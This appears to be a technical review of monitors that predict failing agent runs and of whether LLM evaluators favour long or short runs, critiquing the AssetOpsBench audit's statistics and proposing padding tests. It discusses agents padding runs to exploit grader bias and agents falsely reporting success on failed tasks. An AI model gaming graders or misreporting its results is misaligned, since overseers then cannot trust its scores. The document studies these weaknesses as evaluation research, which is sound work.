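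Shi and Assunção also found, in runs by seven recent models on SWE-bench Verified, that adding features of the run to a prediction based on the task's difficulty and the model's overall ability barely changed AUROC. Choosing a model for each bug from its description gained only 0.41 points over always using the best model, though their selection method was simple. Passing every failed task to a second model gained 6.9 points, which they attribute to the second attempt itself, not to a better match between model and bug. This figure assumes that the operator can identify every failure.

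### Why do other studies report savings?

EarlyEval reduced the number of steps by 13% to 26% on three benchmarks, and 89% to 97% of its early verdicts were correct. It is designed to estimate an agent's benchmark score, so it stops runs that are predicted to succeed as well as those predicted to fail. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping predicted successes accounted for 10.6 percentage points of the 26.0% reduction in steps. That part of the reduction is useful to a benchmark organiser, who needs only the verdict, but not to a user who needs the finished patch.

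Shi and colleagues found that estimated scores on SWE-bench Verified differed from the real ones by an average of 1.1 percentage points, and the ranking of 16 agents hardly changed. A looser threshold saved 63.4% of steps but raised the error to 4.1 points. With the stricter threshold, EarlyEval overestimated agents' scores by 0.8 points on average but underestimated each of the top three. This may be chance, but a predictor trained on older agents could plausibly underestimate a new one that solves tasks they all failed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) also describes stopping runs early on a prediction of either success or failure. It reports 20% fewer steps on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, with 16% of the early predictions wrong.

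FailFast is more like the monitors in the replay because it stops only runs that it predicts will fail. Wang and colleagues report that it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four models, with a threshold meant to stop 5% of successful runs. At the highest saving (g = 0.204, f = 0.05), successes per token rise by about 19%. A rule based only on step count saved 10.0% to 12.0%, more than half as much, without reading the log.

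Three features of FailFast may help it detect failing runs better than the monitor in the replay:

- It raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, by which time attempts at the same task have had longer to diverge. Late alarms can still save a lot. With the 5,000-token prompt and 1,000 added tokens per step from the earlier example, stopping a 100-step run at step 40 avoids 82% of its input.
- Its training includes test progress. Wang and colleagues replayed the agent's commands, tested the unfinished patches and trained the monitor to estimate how many of the originally failing tests now passed. For one model, this raised the share of failures caught at the 5% setting from 35.5% to 41.7%, though it made no consistent difference at looser settings.
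- Its training also includes pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. Pairs alone do not seem to be enough, because Srinivasan and colleagues trained a similar monitor on such pairs and its within-task AUROC at 20,000 tokens was 0.50.

The two studies also measure different things. Wang and colleagues compare FailFast with attempting every task and letting every run finish. In that comparison, a monitor can save tokens by stopping runs of hard tasks, which an operator with a good allocation policy would seldom attempt. An operator who has to attempt every task does save those tokens, but the savings do not show that the same monitor would improve on such a policy.

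In Wang and colleagues' tests, restarting flagged runs helped more when the new attempt could reuse the stopped run's edits. At the 25% setting, restarting from scratch raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could inspect and apply the earlier edits, the rate reached 71.8%. Restarting from scratch used 18.2% more tokens than running each task once, and restarting with access to the edits used 43.8% more, so some of the difference in success could come from the extra computation.

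An operator can also use early predictions to choose which of several unfinished runs to continue. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that this approach matched the best alternative method while using 15.3% of its tokens for one model and 74.2% for another. If the runs are all attempts at the same bug, such savings require information about the runs themselves, not just the bug.

### When an accurate warning does harm

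Some monitors intervene and let the run continue. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to what the agent read. On HotpotQA questions, every version of the intervention lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5% or less, while GLM-4.7's fell by 0 to 4 percentage points.

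Interruption itself seems to have caused most of the harm, whether or not the critic triggered it. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted and 49% when interruptions were random but equally frequent. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed.

If p is the failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues and d the share of successes that it ruins, the success rate changes by

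pr − (1 − p)d

Intervention therefore helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, p was about 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. These values give a threshold of 0.82 and a predicted gain of about 4.5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before deploying a monitor. The pilot should also include repeated runs without the critic. An agent that succeeds 57% of the time will fail on a second attempt at some tasks it solved on the first, and in a single comparison those failures would look like damage from the critic.

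### Uses that need no link to success

Token counts can be used for billing even when no one knows why runs fail. Bai and colleagues point out that users also pay for unsuccessful runs and usually learn the price only when the run ends. A useful bill lists new input, cached input and output tokens separately because their prices differ.

Past token counts also help with capacity planning, even though individual runs are hard to predict. If the standard deviation of token use per run equals the mean, the total for 1,000 independent runs has a standard deviation of only about 3% of the expected total. A limit for a single run needs to be based on the upper end of the distribution, since even repeated attempts at the same task vary widely in token use. Agents' forecasts of their own token use are too low to set such limits, but Bai and colleagues suggest they could serve as rough alerts before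 an expensive run.

Token use per solved task is the number of tokens used in all runs, including failures, divided by the number of solved tasks. Calculating it requires outcome labels, but it doesn't depend on token use predicting success. In *DeployBench*, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 26 of 51 tasks, using 1.63 million tokens per success and 2.69 million per failure. Its token use per solved task was therefore 4.2 million, more than two and a half times that of a successful run.

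A monitor's own cost belongs in the total. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, express this as

new cost per solve / old cost per solve = (1 − g + m)/(1 − f)

where m is the monitor's cost as a share of the original cost of the runs. Stopping saves money only if g is greater than m + f. They tested their own small monitor, StopLoss, and several large models as judges. On 425 SWE-bench Verified runs that cost $28.44 in total, the judge GPT-5.6 Sol cost another $33.20 and more than doubled the cost per solved task. StopLoss ranked failures slightly less well, but its checks cost $0.44 and it reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5%.

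Stopping runs early can lower the cost per solved task but also reduce the number of tasks solved. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks, StopLoss reduced this cost by 24.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but it also stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Liang and colleagues report both the cost and the share of successes kept, so an operator can judge whether the saving is worth the lost successes.

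A program can detect literal loops, in which an agent repeats the same call with the same arguments, gets the same result and changes nothing in between. Such repetition wastes tokens whether or not the run eventually succeeds. Tool-call entropy is a poor substitute for this check, because ten different searches and ten identical ones both have an entropy of zero. An agent may have good reason to repeat a call, though, such as to reread a file after editing it or to check whether a slow program has finished.

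## Does a negative correlation show that an evaluator does not favour long runs?

Patel and colleagues provide the clearest example of using execution statistics to argue that an evaluator is unbiased. In the competition they analysed, held at the data science conference CODS 2025, teams improved agents that answer questions about industrial equipment. One question asked which faults temperature sensors could detect in a chiller, a machine that cools buildings. A language model graded the runs. If it favoured long or elaborate ones, teams could have gained points by making their agents do unnecessary work.

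To check whether the evaluator favours long runs, Patel and colleagues calculated 32 features of each of 56 runs and correlated them with task success. Success correlated negatively with tokens (−0.39), steps (−0.36), API calls (−0.36) and tool-call entropy (−0.43), so successful runs tended to be shorter and to concentrate on fewer tools. Patel and colleagues conclude that the evaluator does not reward verbosity, length or complicated tool use, and say the analysis confirms that it is robust and unbiased.

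It is reasonable to argue from a negative correlation that an evaluator does not favour long runs. Language models that grade text often prefer longer answers, so one might expect this evaluator to pass long runs too easily. If it did so often enough, long runs would pass more often than short ones, and the correlation would be positive. Patel and colleagues found negative correlations on all four measures. Every team in the competition had to use Llama-3-70B, so differences in model strength, a common confounder, can't explain the result.

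Erratic grading is also an unlikely explanation. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), who introduced the underlying benchmark in *AssetOpsBench*, had an evaluator grade each run five times and found 97.3% agreement on whether the agent had completed the task. But an evaluator with a fixed preference for long runs would be just as consistent.

The argument's weak point is the phrase "often enough". The evaluator must wrongly pass a certain share of long runs before the correlation turns positive, and that share depends on how often long runs really succeed. The audit did not measure how often they do.

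### What would an unbiased evaluator do?

Let J be the evaluator's verdict, Y the true outcome and X a feature of the run, such as its length. The evaluator is unbiased with respect to X if

P(J | Y, X) = P(J | Y)

An evaluator is unbiased with respect to run length if it passes the same share of long runs as short ones, both among runs that truly succeeded and among runs that truly failed. It can still pass failed runs or fail successful ones, as long as each error rate is the same for long and short runs.

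Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, split this condition into two quantities. The sensitivity s(x) is the share of true successes with feature value x that the evaluator passes, and the specificity t(x) is the share of true failures with that value that it rejects. An evaluator is unbiased if neither changes with x. If θ(x) is the true success rate, the share of runs that pass is

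P(J = pass | X = x) = s(x)θ(x) + [1 − t(x)][1 − θ(x)]

A correlation between length and verdicts only describes how the evaluator's pass rate changes with run length x. The pass rate can fall under a perfectly fair evaluator because long runs fail more often. It can also fall when the evaluator wrongly passes a growing share of failures as runs get longer, provided that true success falls faster. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the true outcomes Y as well as the verdicts J.

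The audit's only outcome variable is "task success", which is almost certainly the evaluator's own verdict. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model produces all six scores on the competition's platform, including task completion. The agents' logs also contain a "review status", but that comes from another language model. If people had labelled the 56 runs independently, the correlations would describe the agents and would not involve the evaluator. In each case, the audit lacks either J or Y.

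*AssetOpsBench* compares an evaluator with four human experts, who judged a sample of 40 tasks, and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 for task completion. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. The paper does not make clear whether 0.62 is the agreement between the evaluator and the experts or among the experts. In either case, the comparison does not separate long runs from short ones. The experts also read the same material as the evaluator, including the agent's reasoning, so a long and impressive run could have swayed them too.

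The four statistics are also only loosely related to what the evaluator reads. The benchmark's evaluator receives the question, a description of the expected answer, the agent's reasoning and its final response, but not the token count. The competition's token count covers everything sent to the model over the whole run, and in agent runs most of that is usually earlier text sent again. An agent could therefore use many tokens and still give a short answer. A preference for wordy answers, the usual meaning of verbosity bias, might hardly affect the correlation with token use.

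### A biased evaluator can produce a negative correlation

Suppose 90 of 100 short runs truly succeed, and 10 of 100 long runs do. The table shows three evaluators' verdicts, which differ only on the long runs.

| Evaluator | Short runs passed | Long runs passed | Correlation between length and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 90 | 10 | −0.80 |
| Also passes 30% of long failures | 90 | 37 | −0.55 |
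| Rejects half of long successes | 90 | 5 | −0.85 |

The second evaluator passes all 10 long successes and 27 of the 90 long failures, but none of the 10 short failures. It clearly favours length, since a failed run has a 30% chance of passing if it is long and no chance if it is short. For two groups of equal size, the correlation is the difference between their pass rates divided by 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the overall pass rate. Here that is

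(0.37 − 0.90) / (2√(0.635 × 0.365)) = −0.55

By the audit's reasoning, this strongly negative correlation would show that the evaluator does not favour long runs. The correlation would reach zero only if the evaluator passed 80 of the 90 long failures, or 89%. In this example, the audit's test would miss any weaker preference for long runs.

The third evaluator is biased against long runs and has the most negative correlation of the three. If a more negative correlation were better evidence of fairness, it would look fairer than the evaluator that is always correct. The audit tests only for a preference for long runs. A preference for short runs is also a bias, so the audit can't support the broader conclusion that the evaluator is unbiased towards styles of agent.

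An evaluator could agree closely with people overall and still have either bias. The evaluator that favours long runs is right about 173 of the 200 runs, which gives a kappa of 0.73, higher than the 0.62 in the benchmark's human check.

Even a modest bias can matter in a competition. For example, two agents might each truly succeed in 50 of 100 runs, with all their successes short, but the first agent's failures are long and the second's are short. An evaluator that passes 30% of long failures and makes no other mistakes would score the first agent at 65% and the second at 50%. The two agents are equally good, but their scores differ by 15 percentage points, even though the correlation between length and verdict over the 200 runs is −0.32, close to the audit's figures.

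### Real evaluators err in both directions

Both kinds of bias appear in tests of real evaluators. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied runs from AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. Programs check the changes to the apps' data, so the true outcomes do not depend on a language model. Advani gave three evaluators the API calls from 200 runs and asked whether the agent had completed its task. All 200 runs had failed, but the agent had reported success in half of them and admitted failure in the rest.

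The evaluators distinguished the two kinds of failure barely better than chance (best AUROC 0.54). Advani found that they treated longer and more complex sequences of calls as evidence of success. Every run had failed, so this preference can't reflect a real difference in success between long and short runs. Telling the evaluators that calls that only read data cannot complete a task that requires a change did not solve the problem.

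*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a related "Effort Bias", in which evaluators treat more tool use as more helpful, whether or not the tools are relevant. An agent could exploit this by padding its run with irrelevant calls.

There is also evidence of bias against long runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, the collection of expert-labelled web-agent runs. Among runs that experts judged successful, three evaluators passed 84.0%, 88.4% and 87.6% of those in the shortest third, but only 18.2%, 36.4% and 47.7% of those in the longest third, which includes runs that reached a step limit. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that length alone may not explain the drop. For example, the longer runs could involve tasks that are harder to grade.

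Whatever the cause, these three evaluators missed far more successes among long runs than among short ones. This lowers the correlation between length and verdicts, so the evaluators would tend to look better under the audit's method. The uneven error rates can also distort comparisons between agents. When the analysts corrected each agent's score using error rates measured on the other agents, the corrected scores ranged from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low.

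The same reasoning can also lead us to infer a bias where there may be none. The *AssetOpsBench* paper tested GPT-4.1 in one set-up where it chose each action after seeing the last result and another where it planned all the steps in advance. On questions that needed a single specialist agent, it averaged 6.0 steps in the first set-up and 2.6 in the second. Across all questions, the evaluator judged 65% of tasks complete in the first and 38% in the second. If a negative correlation between length and verdicts shows that an evaluator doesn't favour long runs, this positive relation should suggest that it does. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 works better when it can react to results, which also takes more steps.

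### Could the mix of questions produce −0.39?

The competition's questions differed greatly in difficulty and token use, so difficulty could produce a negative correlation even if token use was unrelated to the verdict within each question.

The retrospective's tables allow a rough calculation of how large this effect could be. They give the average and spread of token use for each question type, and the evaluator's pass rate for each of the 11 questions in the development phase. The table below combines these figures, with pass rates averaged by question type.

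| Type of question | Number of questions | Average tokens | Standard deviation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work orders | 3 | 244,200 | 185,600 | 0.3% |
| Sensor data | 2 | 84,500 | 125,900 | 51.8% |
| Failure modes | 2 | 64,900 | 70,700 | 58.0% |
| Several agents working together | 2 | 62,900 | 64,200 | 47.4% |
| Forecasting models | 2 | 34,800 | 58,500 | 79.9% |

If an analyst draws the same number of runs from each of the 11 questions, the average run uses 111,500 tokens and has a 43.2% chance of passing. The covariance between tokens and success, which is the average product of their deviations from these means, is −22.70 when tokens are in thousands. The work orders and the forecasting questions account for almost all of it, because runs on work orders use many tokens and nearly always fail, while runs on forecasting questions use few and usually pass.

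The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of success is √(0.432 × 0.568), or 0.4953. If every run used exactly the average number of tokens for its type of question, the standard deviation of tokens would be 82.64 thousand, and the correlation would be

−22.70 / (82.64 × 0.4953) = −0.55

Real runs vary around those averages. Adding the reported spread raises the standard deviation of tokens to 146.24 thousand. If this extra variation has nothing to do with success, the covariance stays the same and the correlation becomes

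−22.70 / (146.24 × 0.4953) = −0.31

The published figure of −0.39 lies between the two. The mix of questions alone can therefore produce a correlation of about that size, even if runs that use more tokens fail no more often on any given question than runs that use fewer.

The same method works for API calls. Work-order questions averaged 13.5 calls and forecasting questions 6.1. If every run made the average number of calls for its type, the correlation with success would be −0.45. Variation within each type would weaken this correlation, as it did for tokens, so the published −0.36 is again about what the mix of questions could produce. The retrospective does not report tool-call entropy by type of question, so its correlation of −0.43 can't be checked this way. But entropy tends to rise with the number of calls, so the four correlations are not independent evidence.

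Patel and colleagues do not report which questions the 56 runs came from, and the calculation depends heavily on this. Without the three work-order questions, the two token estimates shrink from −0.55 and −0.31 to −0.21 and −0.04. An audit with few work-order runs might therefore have found almost no correlation, even with the same evaluator. With the 11 questions from the final evaluation phase instead, the estimates are −0.52 and −0.29.

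The evaluation-phase estimates are a little weaker partly because of question Q201 ("What types of time series analysis are supported?"). It had the lowest average token use of any question in the competition, at 20,000 tokens, and all 35 graded runs failed. Q201 does not fit the association that Patel and colleagues report between success and concise, controlled runs.

They interpret the failures on Q201 as the agents declining to act instead of inventing an answer. That may be right, but a fault in the grading of this question could also explain the scores. All 35 runs scored zero on all six measures, including clarity, while agents passed the other forecasting question in the same phase 74.3% of the time. Reading a few of the runs would show which explanation is correct.

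The calculation also uses the evaluator's pass rates without checking whether its judgements were correct. It shows that differences between questions could produce the correlation, but not why the evaluator rejected nearly every work-order run. The agents may have failed, or the evaluator may have rejected some correct answers because the runs were long and hard to follow.

A better check would compare passed and failed runs of the same question. The competition has plenty of data for this. On question Q604, for example, the evaluator graded 242 runs and passed 55.0%. If the negative correlation disappeared within such questions, the mix of questions would be the likely cause. Checking whether the verdicts were correct would still require the kinds of test described in the next section.

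### How much can 56 runs show?

With 56 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.57 to −0.11 for a correlation of −0.36, and about −0.59 to −0.14 for the token correlation of −0.39. The second interval contains both estimates based on the mix of questions alone (−0.55 and −0.31), so the audit can't distinguish the published token correlation from either one.

The audit also tested 32 features. Even if none were related to success, one or two would probably reach the 5% significance level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides that 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.16%. Of the four published correlations, only the one for tool-call entropy passes, with a p-value of about 0.1%, compared with about 0.3% for tokens and 0.6% for steps and API calls. The correction is stricter than necessary when features overlap as much as these do, so the correlations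 may well be real. The main difficulty is interpreting them, because a real correlation does not establish that the evaluator is fair.

The 56 runs are also not independent. The competition had only 22 questions, so many of the runs must share a question. Two runs of the same work-order question are likely to be long and unsuccessful, so the second adds less information than a run of a new question would.

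The size of this effect depends on how much of the variation lies between questions. In the development data, differences between questions account for about 41% of the variance in success, and differences between types of question for about 32% of the variance in tokens. If the 56 runs were spread evenly over 11 questions, there would be about 5.1 runs per question. A standard approximation for clustered data then multiplies the variance of the estimate by

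1 + (5.1 − 1) × 0.41 × 0.32 = 1.54

The 56 runs would provide about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval for the token correlation would widen to about −0.64 to −0.07. Runs by the same team's agent may also resemble each other, which would widen the interval further.

Ameur and colleagues show that ignoring such clusters can be misleading. They simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent wrongly found a difference between at least two systems in 18.8% of the simulations. When the analysis accounted for similarities between tasks from the same repository, the figure fell to 3.5%.

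More runs would narrow the intervals but would not show whether the evaluator is biased. In the earlier example, the evaluator that favours long runs would still have a correlation of −0.55, only measured more precisely. Coding agents' failed runs are usually longer than their successful ones even when tests, rather than a language model, decide the outcome, so an auditor should expect a negative correlation in many collections of runs whether or not the evaluator is fair.

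### What the competition's results support

In the 56 audited runs, any preference for length was too weak to make long runs pass more often than short ones. This makes an extreme bias unlikely, such as passing nearly every long run whatever its result. But padding could still have helped a team, because the evaluator might pass a padded failure more often than a short one.

The retrospective's results for individual questions are better evidence than the correlation. Runs on work-order questions used the most tokens and API calls of any type. Across the two phases, the evaluator graded 832 of these runs and passed only two. If all 832 had truly failed, an evaluator that passed 30% of long failures, like the one in the example, would have passed about 250. On work-order questions, at least, the evaluator did not give agents credit for long runs.

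The more plausible concern for these questions is that the evaluator rejected runs that had succeeded. Question Q400 was a simple request for one machine's work orders from 2017. The evaluator judged that 60.5% of the runs took the right sequence of actions, but that only 0.8% retrieved the right data. It also recorded hallucinations in 75.3% of the runs, so the agents may have called the right tools and then made up the results. The description of the expected answer could also be wrong, or the evaluator could have misread correct results. An expert with access to the database could settle this by checking a few dozen runs.

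The work-order results provide little evidence about the other questions, which determined nearly all the scores. On the eight other development questions, pass rates ranged from 22.5% to 81.1%, so the evaluator had many more chances to pass failures and reject successes. The retrospective does not break down those verdicts by run length.

A single wrong verdict on these questions could have affected the prizes. Under the competition's scoring formula, each question was worth 1.1 to 3.3 points of a team's final score, depending on the track and phase, and the top two teams finished 0.23 points apart.

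## How can an evaluator be tested for favouring long or short runs?

An auditor can collect runs with known outcomes and compare the evaluator's mistakes on long and short runs of the same task. They can also lengthen a run without changing its result and check whether the evaluator's verdict changes. The AssetOpsBench competition audit only correlated run statistics with success and used neither method.

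### Comparing mistakes on long and short runs

The comparison works best with one agent's repeated attempts at the same tasks. The auditor:

1. establishes the true outcome of each run from tests, an end-state check or people who have not seen the evaluator's verdict;
2. calls a run long if it exceeds the median length for its task, and short otherwise;
3. has the evaluator grade every run;
4. compares long and short runs on two error rates, the share of failures that the evaluator passes (false passes) and the share of successes that it rejects (false failures).

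A second language model is a poor source of labels because it may make the same mistakes as the evaluator. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-agent runs in which different evaluators' verdicts were still related among runs with the same outcome and similar length.

Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts at one task, half of them long:

| True outcome | Length | Runs | Passed | Rejected | Error rate |
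|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Short | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Failure | Long | 70 | 21 | 49 | 30% |
| Success | Short | 80 | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| Success | Long | 30 | 27 | 3 | 10% |

The evaluator passes 74% of the short runs and 48% of the long ones, but it is three times as likely to pass a failed run if that run is long.

With many tasks, the auditor can fit a logistic model:

log[p/(1 − p)] = α_k + βY + γL + δYL

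Here p is the chance that the evaluator passes a run, and α_k describes how lenient it is on task k. Y is 1 for a true success and 0 for a failure, while L is 1 for a long run and 0 for a short one. Going from a short run to a long one changes the log-odds of passing by γ for failures and by γ + δ for successes. In the table, the odds of passing a failure rise from 2/18 to 21/49, a factor of 3.86, so γ = ln 3.86 = 1.35. The odds of passing a success are 9 at either length, so γ + δ = 0 and δ = −1.35. For an evaluator with no length bias, γ and δ are both zero.

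Leaving out δ and reading the bias from a single coefficient could hide an effect of length. An evaluator that loses track of long runs may pass more failures and also reject more successes, and the two effects could cancel. This is a realistic concern because in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, evaluators' accuracy dropped sharply on runs above 32,000 tokens, and several did worse than chance.

If each task has only a few runs, estimating a separate α_k for every task distorts the other coefficients. Conditional logistic regression avoids this by comparing only runs of the same task. A simpler option is a permutation test, which Li (2026) used in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* to test whether evaluators treat coding agents differently. Li shuffled verdicts 9,999 times among runs with the same task and outcome to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. An auditor can test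 for a length preference by shuffling verdicts between long and short runs with the same task and outcome.

Li's results also show why the test should compare runs from the same agent. Across 35 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, evaluators were more likely to pass failed patches from more capable agents, even on the same task (average rank correlation 0.82). The evaluators saw only the bug report and the patch, so the number of steps could not have influenced them directly. But if the more capable agents also took more steps, a comparison that mixed agents would wrongly suggest that the evaluators favoured long runs.

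### How wrong labels can imitate bias

Errors in the labels can make a fair evaluator look biased, even if the errors are equally common among long and short runs. Suppose 800 of 1,000 short runs and 300 of 1,000 long runs succeed. The benchmark's tests wrongly fail 5% of the successful runs in each group, and the evaluator judges every run correctly.

The tests label 240 short runs as failures, but 40 of these actually succeeded, and the evaluator correctly passes them. The tests also label 715 long runs as failures, including 15 that succeeded and that the evaluator correctly passes. The evaluator therefore appears to wrongly pass 16.7% of failed short runs and 2.1% of failed long runs, which looks like a strong bias against long runs. Comparing runs of the same task helps if the success rates of long and short runs differ less within a task than across tasks. But this comparison can still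 show a false difference if the tests misjudge long runs more often than short ones.

Human labels are too unreliable for this problem to be ignored. Li reports that two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 web-agent runs that both labelled. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones, and their annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing disputed cases. Labellers in both studies disagreed on about one run in nine, so labelling errors could easily account for a 10-point difference in false passes.

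Rechecking some of the labels would show how serious the problem is. The sample should include runs where the label and the verdict agree, since rechecking only the disagreements can only change labels in the evaluator's favour. Li's sample of 489 patches included both kinds. The adjudicator saw the developers' fix but not the test results or the evaluators' verdicts. However, it was itself a language model, GPT-5.5, and could make the same mistakes as the evaluators.

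### How many runs does the comparison need?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-pass rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

failed runs of each length. Detecting a difference between 10% and 20% takes 196 short failures and 196 long ones. Detecting a difference between 40% and 50% takes 385 of each, or about 1,540 runs in total if half of all attempts fail. The higher rates are realistic for coding. In Li's study, the median false-pass rate across agents was 40% for GPT-6 Sol and about 66% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Testing for a difference in false failures requires a similar calculation for the successful runs.

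The human check of the AssetOpsBench evaluator covered only 40 tasks, far too few to test whether it favours long or short runs. Patel and colleagues used the check mainly to choose an evaluator. They chose Llama-4-Maverick because it agreed with the experts better than GPT-4.1, which matched the experts' judgments 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. If half of the runs had failed and half of those were long, an auditor would be comparing ten long failures with ten short ones. With a false-pass rate around 20%, the standard error of the difference in false-pass rates would be 18 percentage points.

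Larger collections already exist. The 931 phone-agent runs include 439 failures, enough to detect a difference between 10% and 20%. But each task has at most four runs, all by different agents, so an auditor could not compare runs of the same task by the same agent. Silva and colleagues' coding runs would be better, because the same agent attempted each task several times. Tests have already determined the outcomes, so the auditor would only need the evaluator's grades.

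### Adding steps without changing the result

In a padding test, the auditor inserts steps into a run that cannot affect the outcome, such as opening a file that the agent has already read. The auditor executes these steps so that the log contains real outputs, then checks that the final result is the same. The evaluator grades the original and padded versions separately. Any systematic difference between the grades must come from the padding, because the task, the agent and the outcome have not changed.

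The test should add extra steps to both failed and successful runs, to check whether padding can make the evaluator pass a failure or reject a success. If an evaluator already passes most failures, padding them can't raise its pass rate much, and evaluators differ a lot in leniency. Wang and colleagues examined phone-agent runs that nearly all of the grading methods they tested got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, 30 of the 48 errors were rejected successes, while with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were false passes.

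An evaluator can give different verdicts on the same run. When Wang and colleagues graded the same 100 runs three times, the verdict varied on six runs with GPT-5-mini and on four with Gemini 3 Flash. An auditor therefore has to count changes in both directions. Suppose padding 140 failed runs turns 20 rejections into passes and six passes into rejections. The net gain of 14 passes, or 10 percentage points, is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). With this amount of random variation, about 140 failed runs give an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point effect. This test needs far fewer runs than a comparison of separate long and short runs, because each padded run is compared with its own original.

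*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why an evaluator's results on altered runs should be compared with its results on the originals. Mohammadi inserted faults into correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and asked an evaluator to find them. An evaluator that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It could not detect these faults, so the flags only reflected how often it flagged runs with such replies. Subtracting the flag rate on the original runs reveals this. Likewise, the pass rate of padded runs doesn't show whether an evaluator favours long runs unless it is compared with the pass rate of the originals.

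The position of the padding can matter as much as its length. A common error in Wang and colleagues' GPT-5-mini results was to rely on the last screenshot and miss that the agent had completed the task earlier. Padding at the end of a run could cause this error by moving the evidence of success away from the final screen, whereas padding at the start might have no effect. The auditor should also check what the evaluator receives. If its software samples screenshots or cuts off long logs, the padding may never reach the model, or it may displace important evidence.

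Asking the evaluator to explain its verdict cannot replace this test. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two language models pairs of texts with labels such as "written in 1950" or "written in 2025", then swapped the labels. When comparing explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one. None of the models' explanations for their verdicts mentioned the labels. An evaluator that favours long runs could similarly cite the quality of the work in every explanation and never mention length.

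### Are padded runs too artificial?

Agents usually take long because they explore, make mistakes and recover. An evaluator might reject a run padded with 20 pointless steps because the repetition looks like a malfunction, but not object to a naturally long run. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, language models identified needlessly repeated actions in web-agent runs with F1 scores of 84–90%.

Padding runs in several ways helps to separate the effect of length from that of repetition. An auditor could compare ten identical searches with ten different but irrelevant ones, or with ten realistic checks that confirm what the agent already knows. Failed retries are worth testing separately, because *Aligning Agents via Planning* found that evaluators tended to reward an agent for retrying even when it repeated exactly the same failed call. If all these additions move the verdict in the same direction,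 length is the most likely explanation.

The auditor could also remove redundant steps from naturally long runs, then execute the shortened sequence to confirm that it produces the same result. This keeps the remaining work realistic, but it is possible only if later steps do not depend on the deleted ones. Alternatively, the auditor could leave the run unchanged and vary how the log displays it, for example by showing tool outputs in full or in a compact form. Ameur and colleagues have planned such a test but have not yet carried it out. It would measure the evaluator's sensitivity to the amount of text, not the number of steps.

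None of these fully answers the objection. A padding test measures the effect of particular additions, and a bias found only with crude repetition may have little effect on ordinary agents' scores. Such a bias matters more in competitions, where teams could exploit it.

### What have padding tests found?

Most published results are about written answers. KC included a padding test for agents in BabelJudge, a toolkit released in June 2026. The test appends redundant repeated steps to a correct run, has the evaluator choose between the two versions in both orders, and records how often the evaluator picks the longer one. KC reports no results for this test.

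KC reports results for written answers padded with repeated sentences at the end. The evaluator, a small compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, only occasionally preferred the padded answer: in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. The differences between languages are uncertain because each percentage comes from 40 verdicts on ten original answers. English and Hindi differ by only seven verdicts. The padding was also mild, since KC's formula, taken literally, adds one repeated sentence at both severity levels.

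Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used much longer padding. Each of 50 pairs contained an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, written so that a fair evaluator should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Evaluator | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
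| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

The three positive scores are good evidence that some models prefer longer answers, but the evidence that Claude prefers shorter ones is much weaker. With 50 pairs, the standard error can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's score of −0.12 could be chance unless it called most pairs a tie. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut off part of a complete answer, and all five models chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Any preference for short answers therefore did not stop Claude from recognising when a longer one was better.

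An auditor cannot safely assume the direction of length bias from these results. The results also may not carry over to agents, because length can make an answer look thorough but a run look confused. Neither study tested Llama-4-Maverick, the AssetOpsBench evaluator.

### Correcting scores for length

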